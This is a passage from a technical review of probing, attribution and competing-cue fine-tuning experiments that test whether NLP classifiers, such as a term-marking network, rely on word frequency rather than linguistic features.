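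Rare words tend to be split into more pieces, so adding up the scores of a word's pieces could produce a frequency effect that averaging them does not. If *tachycardia* has four pieces and *heart* has one, and each piece scores 0.1, their totals are 0.4 and 0.1 but their averages are equal. Wilming and colleagues add up the scores, as do Chen and Besenk, while Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez average the attention to the pieces.

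If the frequency coefficient remains after all these checks, the scores vary with frequency in a way the other columns don't explain. This would be consistent with reliance on rarity but wouldn't prove it. Rare words also tend to have more specific meanings, and specificity is hard to measure and include in the regression. The attribution method may also contribute. Gradient times input, for instance, depends on the length of a word's vector, which could differ between rare and common words. To measure such effects, the analyst can fit the same regression to scores from a network fine-tuned on randomly shuffled labels. If the frequency coefficient is just as large for that network, the result comes from the method or from pretraining rather than from learning the task.

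A coefficient near zero is not conclusive either. Noisy scores can hide a real effect. Controlling for association can also remove one, because the network may use the same examples that create the association to learn that rare words are terms. Fitting the regression only to words that never occurred in the fine-tuning data avoids this second problem, because the network cannot have memorised labels for them.

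## Probing for linguistic features and for frequency

Probes are small classifiers that test what information a network holds about the words in its input. They predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech or corpus frequency, from the network's internal vectors. Attention weights and attribution scores also describe the input words, but they don't show what information the network holds about them.

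### How a probe is trained

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a fine-tuned term-marking network encodes part of speech. The analyst runs annotated sentences through the network without changing its weights and saves each word's vector at one layer. The simplest probe multiplies the vector *h* by a table of weights *A*, adds constants *b* and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p(\text{label}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

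Training adjusts only *A* and *b*. The analyst then tests the probe on new sentences. An accuracy of 95% means that a rule of this simple form can predict the part of speech of 95% of the words from their vectors.

High probe accuracy on parts of speech doesn't by itself show that the network has learned any grammar, because a large probe with enough training examples could also score well on a network that encodes only the identity of each word. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector can learn from the training labels that *heart* is a noun, and likewise for many other words.

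### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. *Heart* might always be a "verb" and *the* always an "adjective". The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

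An invented comparison shows why this matters:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Larger network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate than the linear probe (97% versus 95%), but its result is weaker evidence about the vectors because it does almost as well on meaningless labels.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did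 not reliably help.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer encoded grammar no better than the second.

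The control task gives a word the same label everywhere, whereas in real text a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task only memorises each word's label. The control therefore measures a probe's ability to memorise words, but not its ability to learn a rule that depends on context.

A bigger problem for the question of frequency is that a probe can have high selectivity even if it detects only frequency. In the first section's example, the rule "rare means term" classifies 900 of the 1,000 candidate words correctly, so a probe for terms that detected only rarity would score 90% on the real labels. It would score only about 50% on random labels, because they have no connection with rarity. Its selectivity would be 40 points, which is excellent.

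The remedy is a control task that preserves the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether a vector taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position, so a control probe can still learn that early positions do better. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, so they had learned something besides position.

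An analyst could shuffle labels within bands of Zipf values in the same way. In the 1,000-word example, shuffling within each band would leave 450 of the 500 rare words and 50 of the 500 common words labelled as terms. The rarity-only probe would score 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would fall from 40 points to zero.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels from the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far. Each new label takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, where *p* is the probability that the current probe assigns to it.

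Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds. Without a useful probe, each label takes one bit to encode. If 50 examples from one set of vectors are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.95, the total is 50 + 950 × 0.074, or about 120 bits. If a probe needs 500 examples from another set of vectors to do as well, the total is about 537 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the property is much easier to extract from the first set.

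This approach needs less tuning of the probe's size than selectivity does, but it has the same weakness with word frequency. The rule that rare words are terms is very easy to learn, so a probe that relied on it would have a short description length.

### Linguistic information after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning erased grammatical information, a classifier would have to rely mostly on surface features. Two studies from 2020 tested whether fine-tuning BERT erases this information and reached different conclusions.

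Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on entailment, question answering and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically). They then trained shallow neural probes on the frozen networks for eight linguistic tasks. The table gives pretrained BERT's F1 scores on four of these tasks, followed by the change in points for two baselines and the three fine-tuned networks. The baselines are BERT's input vectors, which ignore context, and a BERT with random weights.

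| Probing task | Pretrained | Input vectors | Random weights | Entailment | Question answering | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Relation between entities | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered scores by at most about three points, far less than the gap to either baseline, and scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs anyway. In one baseline, a probe on a BERT that had never been trained still reached almost 84 for part of speech, so a probe can score well even when the network has learned no grammar.

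Merchant and colleagues note that earlier work had found fine-tuned models relying on word overlap and other artifacts instead of syntax. They conclude that the syntactic information is still available after fine-tuning, so forgetting can't be the reason, but that the final predictions may not use it.

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, found a greater loss of linguistic information after fine-tuning. They used linear probes on BERT's vector for the start marker at each layer to predict 68 features of whole sentences, such as length, the share of each part of speech and the depth of the syntax tree. Before fine-tuning, predicted and true values had an average rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a baseline that used only sentence length.

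They then fine-tuned ten copies of BERT, each to tell English sentences by native Italian speakers from sentences by native speakers of one other language. Accuracy ranged from 70% for Spanish to 86% for Korean. After fine-tuning, the vectors tended to encode the 68 features less precisely. The models were more likely to label a sentence correctly when its features were easier to read from the vectors. Miaschi and colleagues take this as a sign that the linguistic information helps, but something else about the sentence, such as its length, could affect both how easily its features can be read and whether it is labeled correctly.

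The choice of vector may explain much of the disagreement. Fine-tuning is likely to change the start marker's final vector most, since BERT's classifier relies on it. Merchant and colleagues probed the word vectors instead, using nonlinear probes that could recover information that had become harder to extract. They too found that fine-tuning on entailment and question answering changed mainly the top layers. A term-marking network makes a decision for every word, so fine-tuning may change its word vectors more than it changed those in their models.

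### Recovering frequency from a model

A model's internal vectors also contain information about frequency, though the best evidence comes from pretrained models and from names rather than ordinary words. Merullo and colleagues studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind of fact, they fitted a linear function that converts the model's vector for the subject (*Miles Davis*) into the vector from which the model predicts the answer (*trumpet*). They measured how often this function gave the same answer as the model, and how often using it to edit the subject's vector made the model give a different answer that they had chosen.

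These functions worked better for facts whose subject and answer often appeared together in the pretraining text. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, editing success had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of joint appearances. Merullo and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict how often the answer had occurred in pretraining, using the measurements for each fact, the model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the answer.

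About 70% of the forest's predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count for kinds of fact that were not in its training data. Leaving out the measurements of the linear functions lowered that share by about 30 percentage points. When the forest trained on OLMo was applied to GPT-J without retraining, 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. A forest trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo reached 49%, compared with 41% for guessing the average.

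An error of a factor of ten in either direction is one point on the Zipf scale, so estimates with that accuracy can separate very rare words from very common ones but not much more. Some errors were far larger. *Princess Diana* occurred 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 occurrences when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Predictions of how often a subject and its answer occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

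The forest also used only measurements of how the model handles each fact, not the vectors themselves. A more direct test for a term-marking network would be to train a linear probe to predict Zipf values from word vectors, with different words in the training and test sets so that the probe could not rely on memorised words. Running the probe before and after fine-tuning would show whether frequency had become easier or harder to extract.

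### When frequency passes for syntax

Function words such as *the*, *of* and *were* complicate probing for syntax because they are both grammatically distinct and extremely common. A probe that separates them from nouns and verbs may be detecting their grammatical category or just how common they are.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) use a router that gives each token a position in a 64-dimensional space and chooses the experts nearest to it. They tried to determine whether these positions reflect grammar or frequency.

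They compared function words with the 50 most frequent content words, such as *time* and *city*, and with rarer content words. *Time* should be close to the function words if a word's position depends on its frequency, and close to the rarer content words if it depends on grammar. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when words are closer to their own group than to others. Grouping the words by grammar gave a higher score than grouping them by frequency at all eight layers, and the advantage tended to grow with depth.

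They also matched 15 function words with 15 content words of similar frequency. The router still separated the two groups at every layer, with silhouette scores between 0.18 and 0.46. One expert handled *both* and *each* together with the much more common *were* and *are*.

This is good evidence that frequency alone does not explain the router's behaviour, although the test is small. Words in a pair could differ in frequency by up to a factor of two, and function words differ from content words in other ways too, including length. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe a gradient from frequency in the early layers to syntax in the deeper ones, but grammar had the advantage even in the first layer, so their comparison shows only that this advantage grew. The model is also small, with about 80 million parameters, and had not been fine-tuned for a task.

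Matching words by frequency works for any probe. To test whether a network encodes term status separately from rarity, an analyst could pair each term, whether rare or common like *heart*, with an equally frequent word that is not a term, and test the probe only on these pairs. A probe that had learned only rarity would do no better than chance.

### Reconstructing the vectors

Matching controls for one property at a time. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) control for several at once with an encoding probe. It reverses the usual probe by using linear regression to predict the network's vectors from known features of each word. As with drop-column importance, they then remove a group of features, refit the regression and measure how much more of the variation in the vectors is unexplained.

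The BERT analysis used about 180,000 tokens and two groups of features. The lexical group consisted of fastText vectors, which represent a word's form and meaning without its context, and the syntactic group included part of speech, grammatical role and depth in the syntax tree. Removing the lexical features increased the unexplained variation more, but removing the syntactic ones also increased it at every layer. Word identity therefore can't account for everything that syntax probes find in BERT.

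Another of their experiments used a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with fair accuracy. In the encoding probe, however, phonetic features contributed almost nothing to explaining the variation in those layers, and nearly all of it went unexplained when the speaker's identity was removed. Fine-tuning had preserved the information about sounds but reduced it to a tiny part of the vectors.

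Shen and colleagues did not include word frequency as a feature, but it would be easy to add a column of Zipf frequencies and then remove it to measure its contribution. They warn that a feature group's contribution depends on how many features it has and how rich they are, and a single frequency column can explain only a limited part of the variation in a 768-entry vector. A small contribution would not rule out reliance on frequency, because the final classifier may depend heavily on a small share of the variation.

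### Separating grammaticality from probability

A language model assigns every sentence a probability, which depends partly on how common the words are and tends to be higher for grammatical sentences. A probe for grammaticality might therefore detect only that a sentence is improbable. Two studies from 2026 tested whether pretrained models represent grammaticality separately from probability.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had constructed or judged. In Llama-3.1-8B, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence from BLiMP, a large set of grammatical tests, had a higher probe score than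 a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 76% of the time. The model's own probabilities, adjusted for length, ranked the grammatical sentence higher about 60% of the time. On pairs of sentences that differed in plausibility but not grammar, the probabilities did better than the probe.

Across six models, the rank correlation between probe scores and sentence probabilities on BLiMP was only 0.23 to 0.31. But the models' vectors also contained information about sentence probability, which a separate probe could predict from them with an R² between 0.51 and 0.68.

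The training data also has a frequency cue. For the insertions, Wang and colleagues drew words with equal probability from a list of every distinct word in the corpus, most of which are rare. One damaged sentence contains *Krenz*, for example. A probe could have learned to treat rare words as a sign of bad grammar. That can't explain the whole result, because shuffling a sentence leaves its words unchanged, and paired sentences in BLiMP have nearly the same words.

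Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, turned the cue around. They used a very simple probe that has no weights to adjust. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences, subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical ones, and classifies a new sentence by whether its vector points in the resulting direction:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{gram}}-\mu_{\text{ungram}},\qquad \text{grammatical if }\theta\cdot x>0$$

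In one version, they built this direction from the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would then misclassify new sentences. But accuracy barely changed. The largest average drop for any of the 25 models was 3.2 percentage points.

However, Li and Kim conclude that the probes pick up a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, with grammaticality the larger part. About 11% of probes built from grammatical contrasts also worked on contrasts in plausibility, truth and similar properties, compared with 56% that worked on other grammatical contrasts.

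Probability differs from word frequency, since a string of common words can be very improbable, but the reversed design would also work for frequency. An analyst could train a probe for terms only on common terms and rare non-terms, then test it on ordinary text. If the probe still classified a rare term such as *tachycardia* correctly, rarity could not be the reason.

### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

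These controls help establish what a probe has found, but not whether the model uses it. If syntax probes revealed the knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should do better on grammatical tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) checked this on 32 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They trained three kinds of probe to recover the links between words in a sentence's syntax tree. The best known is the structural probe, which looks for a linear transformation *B* that makes the squared distance between two word vectors match the number of links between the words:

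$$d_{ij}\approx\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

The second probe restricts the transformation to rotating and rescaling the vectors, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. All three were trained on newspaper sentences. Agarwal and colleagues first subtracted each word's input vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning.

The behavioural test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each kind of probe, a regression across the 32 models predicted accuracy on these pairs from the share of links the probe recovered in the grammatical sentences.

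| Probe | Slope | *p*-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model with a probe score ten points higher was only 1.3 points more accurate on the pairs. None of the three relationships was statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP separately. Only the agreement of words like *themselves* with the nouns they refer to was significantly related to syntax probe scores, and only for the first two probes. The researchers are wary of even this result because an isolated correlation can appear without any syntactic explanation. They had trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context.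 This task involves no syntax, yet the probe's score significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

Results for individual sentences were no better. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers picked the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and checked whether the structural probe found it in the same sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated outcomes that each succeed half the time would match 50% of the time. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly higher for the pairs they got right.

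With 32 models, the study could easily miss a modest relationship, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Models could also store syntax in a form that these probes don't capture, or use it well and still fail some pairs for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the syntactic information to see what would happen. Still, their results are a strong reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of how well a model handles grammar.

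Researchers have relied less on probes alone in recent years. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 papers on syntax in language models, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) counted 24 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and nine in 2023. They suggest that researchers may have become more aware of the method's limits, above all its lack of causal evidence.

### What a successful probe establishes

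If a probe beats suitable controls, the vectors contain the property in a form that this type of classifier can extract. A failed probe is less conclusive, because the network may encode the property at another layer or in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

Probes would probably recover both Zipf values and parts of speech from a term-marking network, whether or not the classifier uses either. To find out whether it uses frequency, an analyst has to alter the frequency information in the vectors, for instance by erasing it, and check whether the network still marks the same words as terms.

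## Fine-tuning experiments in which two cues compete

Researchers can also find out what a network uses by fine-tuning it on examples in which a surface feature and a linguistic feature both predict every label. They then test it on examples where the two features predict different labels, and its answers show which feature it learned to follow.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with two yes/no features: whether a sentence contains the word *the* and whether it contains an adjective. Together they make four kinds of sentence.

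| | Has an adjective | No adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Has *the* | The big dog barked (training, label 1) | The dog barked (test) |
| No *the* | A big dog barked (test) | A dog barked (training, label 0) |

The network is trained only on sentences that contain both *the* and an adjective, or neither, so "label 1 means *the*" and "label 1 means an adjective" both fit every example. It is then tested on sentences that contain only one of the two. A network that learned the adjective rule labels "A big dog barked" 1 and "The dog barked" 0, and a network that learned the other rule does the opposite.

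A common preference score is the Matthews correlation between the network's answers and the answers that the linguistic rule would give:

$$\text{score}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of adjective-only sentences that the network labels 1, and *FN* is the number it labels 0. *FP* and *TN* are the same counts for the sentences that have only *the*. Suppose the test contains 500 sentences of each kind, and the network labels 350 of the adjective-only sentences and 200 of the others 1. The score is (350 × 300 − 200 × 150)/√(550 × 500 × 450 × 500), or about 0.30. The score is 1 if the network always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

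A score of zero is harder to interpret. A network scores about zero if it answers at random, if it requires both features and so labels every test sentence 0, or if it accepts either feature and so labels every test sentence 1. Reporting the accuracy in each cell separately would distinguish these cases.

### Learning a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues used this design in a 2020 study to find out how much pretraining a network needs before it favours linguistic features. They combined four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features were whether a sentence had an adjective, an irregular past-tense verb, a main verb ending in *-ing*, or the control construction. "Sue is eager to sleep" has the control construction, because *eager* describes Sue, but "Sue is likely to sleep" does not, because *likely* describes her sleeping.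 The surface features were whether the sentence started with *the*, contained *the*, had *the* before *a*, exceeded a certain length, or was in title case.

A program generated the sentences from templates. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, and for features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they also used different words. A network therefore could not do well by memorising phrases.

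A network's choice between two features shows a preference only if it can learn both, so Warstadt and colleagues added nine control tasks, one per feature, in which only that feature predicted the label. They left out results for any feature on which a network scored below 0.7 in the control task.

The experiments used 13 RoBERTa networks. Twelve were pretrained for the study, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. Each network was fine-tuned 267 times, at three learning rates for each of the nine controls and for each of the four versions of the 20 ambiguous tasks, giving 3,471 runs in total.

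Most networks did almost perfectly on most control tasks, even with very little pretraining. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, which networks pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, all four groups of smaller networks clearly favored surface features overall. Only RoBERTa-base consistently favored linguistic features, and even it followed the surface feature in many runs.

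A network pretrained on a million words could learn, for example, the rule about main verbs when no other rule fit. To choose that rule over an equally accurate surface rule, a network needed somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, more than a thousand times as many.

The evidence that the amount of pretraining text caused the change is weaker for the largest amount. Only one network, RoBERTa-base, was trained on that much text, and its text included news and web pages, while the smaller networks had only Wikipedia and books. The trend among the smaller networks is better controlled, but it appears only in how easily extra examples could change their preference.

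How often the networks relied on a surface feature also depended greatly on which one it was. Most relied on the linguistic feature rather than sentence length, even without much pretraining, but they relied on title case much more often. RoBERTa-base usually used a linguistic rule rather than the presence of *the*, although the word predicted every training label. Word frequency was not among the features, and these results are not a safe guide to where it would rank. Warstadt and colleagues had also tried a feature based on meaning, whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, but dropped it because only RoBERTa-base could learn it even without a competing cue. Whether a word is a term also depends on meaning, so it may be similarly hard to learn.

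### How many counterexamples change the outcome

Each ambiguous task had four versions. In three of them, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1% (10 in 10,000), 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating examples, in which the two features pointed to different labels and the correct label followed the linguistic feature.

| Pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
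|---|---|
| 1 million words | Change incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already changing at 0% |

When irregular verbs competed with title case, models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words reliably learned the verb rule only if 1% of the training examples contradicted the title-case cue, while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%. A strong preference for a surface feature can therefore disappear after a few counterexamples. A perfectly ambiguous training set is an extreme case, because real data usually contains some examples that contradict the cue.

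### Larger models on the same tasks

If pretraining data were the main influence, much larger models should show a much stronger linguistic preference. The BabyLM Challenge tested this in 2023. Entrants trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears by age 13. The organisers then evaluated the models on a set of tasks that included the ambiguous ones.

The organisers also fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of text. It averaged 0.26, only slightly more than RoBERTa-base's 0.24. Several entries did better with a tiny fraction of the text. ELC-BERT, which changes how BERT's layers are connected, scored 0.47, and Contextualizer, which changes the order of the training texts, scored 0.58. Architecture and training order may therefore matter as much as the quantity of text.

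The scores are uncertain, though. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists −0.01 and 0.10 for two versions of ELC-BERT, but the organisers' results list 0.29 and 0.47. One possible reason for the difference is that the averages cover different sets of tasks. According to the same analysis, most entries in the first challenge had negative scores, and later rounds dropped the test.

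### Features that are easier to extract

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why a network relies on one feature rather than another. They proposed that it uses whichever feature is easier to extract from its vectors, unless the training data contains enough evidence against that feature. They measured ease of extraction by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values (explained in the previous section). They then divided the surface feature's description length by the target feature's, so a higher ratio means the target feature is relatively easier to extract.

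The first experiment used a small LSTM with no pretraining to classify sequences of ten numbers. The unreliable cue was always whether the number 2 occurred, but the target feature varied. When the target was whether the number 1 occurred, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contained a 2 but no 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the training data contradicted that cue.

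Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the unreliable cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing *wound* to *wounds* leaves only the cue and makes the sentence ungrammatical. For each pair, they found the smallest share of such counterexamples, from 0% to 50%, at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99.

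The easier the target feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples required was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs in which the target was the easier feature, models learned it without any counterexamples.

This result connects what a network encodes with what it uses, but less directly than it might seem. An ordinary probe keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change while they measured description length. Their measure is therefore close to a test of how quickly fine-tuning picks up each feature alone, so it is less surprising that it predicts which of two competing features the network will use. They also note that they did not show that extractability causes use. Showing this would require making a feature easier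 to extract, perhaps through extra training, and then repeating the fine-tuning.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the method to GPT-2 models trained with rewards instead of labels and reports the same tendency.

### Feature strength in a newer model

Competitions between many features can also produce a ranking. Each feature gets a number called its strength, like a chess player's rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature a classifier will follow and how firmly. Experiments from August 2026 ranked 37 features this way in Qwen3-1.7B, a small decoder model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next word. The features included the language of a text, its tone, whether it contained code and whether it used technical jargon.

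The feature strengths correctly predicted which feature would win in 92% of pairs for fine-tuned models and 97% for linear probes on the original model's vectors. But the feature rankings for fine-tuned models and probes were fairly different, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Probes mostly relied on whichever feature changed the text's average vector more. Fine-tuned models did so less consistently and were often much more sensitive to small marks, such as a single inserted string. An instruction naming the intended feature usually made the fine-tuned model rely on it more but hardly affected the probe.

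An analyst therefore can't train a probe on ambiguous data and assume that a fine-tuned network would rely on the same feature. A single fine-tuning run can also be unreliable. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of runs produced a model that gave almost every text the same label, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

In these experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training data, so percentages would be hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. AI agents did most of the experimental work and nobody checked the code in detail, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. Jargon is related to word rarity, but the 37 features did not include corpus frequency itself.

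### Changing how often a word occurs

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) manipulated frequency most directly, in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They studied subject–verb agreement and changed the pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning data. BERT was given sentences with the verb hidden and scored the verb's singular and plural forms. Many of the sentences were grammatical but nonsensical, so that meaning could not help identify the correct form.

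When trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, BERT chose the wrong verb form in 3.2% of natural sentences and 16.8% of nonsense ones. Its mistakes depended heavily on the relative frequency of the two forms, which can differ greatly. *Combat* is about a hundred times as frequent as *combats*, partly because it is also a noun. In nonsense sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent.

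To test whether frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the pretraining text and put back a chosen number. In one set of experiments, they made each verb's singular and plural forms equally frequent and pretrained a new BERT for each of nine frequencies from 1 to 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. In another set, they kept one form's frequency fixed and varied the other's. Errors on the fixed-frequency form rose as the other form became more frequent.

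Probes suggested that the two effects had different causes. When both forms were rare, a probe often failed to identify the verb as singular or plural from its vector, which accounted for much of the error. When one form was more common than the other, the probe could identify the rarer form's number just as well as before, so BERT had encoded it, but BERT still tended to choose the common form.

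This distinction would also help in studying terms. A network might misclassify rare words because it has poor vectors for them, not because it has learned a rule about rarity. To show that it relies on frequency, a study would have to find the errors that such a rule predicts, with rare non-terms marked as terms and common terms missed.

The experiment does not show that fine-tuned classifiers rely on frequency. It tested BERT on filling gaps in text, a task where pretraining rewards guessing common words. A term-marking network only labels words that are already in its input.

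### Cues that are right most of the time

In natural datasets, cues usually predict many of the labels but not all. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) studied such partial correlations in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, which compares two types of classifier. A discriminative classifier, such as a fine-tuned BERT, estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

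Kasa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. They varied how often they paired slang with positive reviews and Shakespearean English with negative ones, from an even split to a 90/10 split. They assigned styles to the test sentences at random. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of style and sentiment.

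At 90/10, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 0.27, and a generative GPT-2's was close to zero. BERT did much worse than guessing on at least one group, even though a tenth of its training examples contradicted the cue. Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 0.90 for both models, but this can't come from the same test if the four groups were equal in size, because GPT-2's near-zero group would keep its overall accuracy from going much above 0.75. An accuracy of 0.90 would make sense for a test set that kept the training correlation.

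BERT and GPT-2 differ in many ways besides how they assign labels. For a fairer comparison, Kasa and colleagues trained small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data in which a cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative networks again had lower worst-group accuracy. A plausible reason is that a generative classifier has to model everything that tends to accompany a label, including the cue, whereas a discriminative one can ignore anything unnecessary for predicting the label.

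The difference is not a general weakness of decoder models. One test used a large set of online comments labelled as toxic or not and grouped by the identities they mention. Worst-group accuracy was 0.448 for pretrained BERT, 0.328 for the generative GPT-2, and 0.406 for a GPT-2 that read the comment first and then predicted the label as the next word. Among medium-sized models without pretraining, this last version did better than BERT, by 0.529 to 0.433. Each figure for a language model comes from a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

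These experiments use a style or an identity as the cue. A frequency cue instead belongs to thousands of words, most of which may never occur in the training data. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the experiment with *honestly* described in the first section, also tested a cue spread over many words. They started each text with a sentence naming the place where the author wrote it, and the test used places that had not occurred in training. The more intense the emotion in the text, the more likely the place was to be a country rather than a city. BERT's accuracy was 0.915 with this pattern and 0.337 when they reversed it.

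BERT had therefore learned a property that many words share and applied it to new words, which it would also have to do to use rarity. The cue was easier to find than rarity would be, because it was always in the same sentence at the start of the text. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not consistently more robust.

### Designing the experiment for terms

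None of these studies tests corpus frequency against a linguistic feature in fine-tuning, but their design could be adapted to do so. The dataset of 1,000 words in the first section contains 450 rare terms and 450 common words that are not terms. A network fine-tuned on only these 900 words could separate them perfectly by either rarity or term status. The test would then use common terms such as *heart* and rare non-terms such as *p-value* that the network had not seen in fine-tuning.

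An experimenter has to replace *heart* to get a rarer word, so the rare and common words would have to match in length and number of subword pieces. Otherwise, a network that had learned to count pieces would seem to follow frequency. Specificity would remain a confound, since it is part of what makes a word a specialist term.

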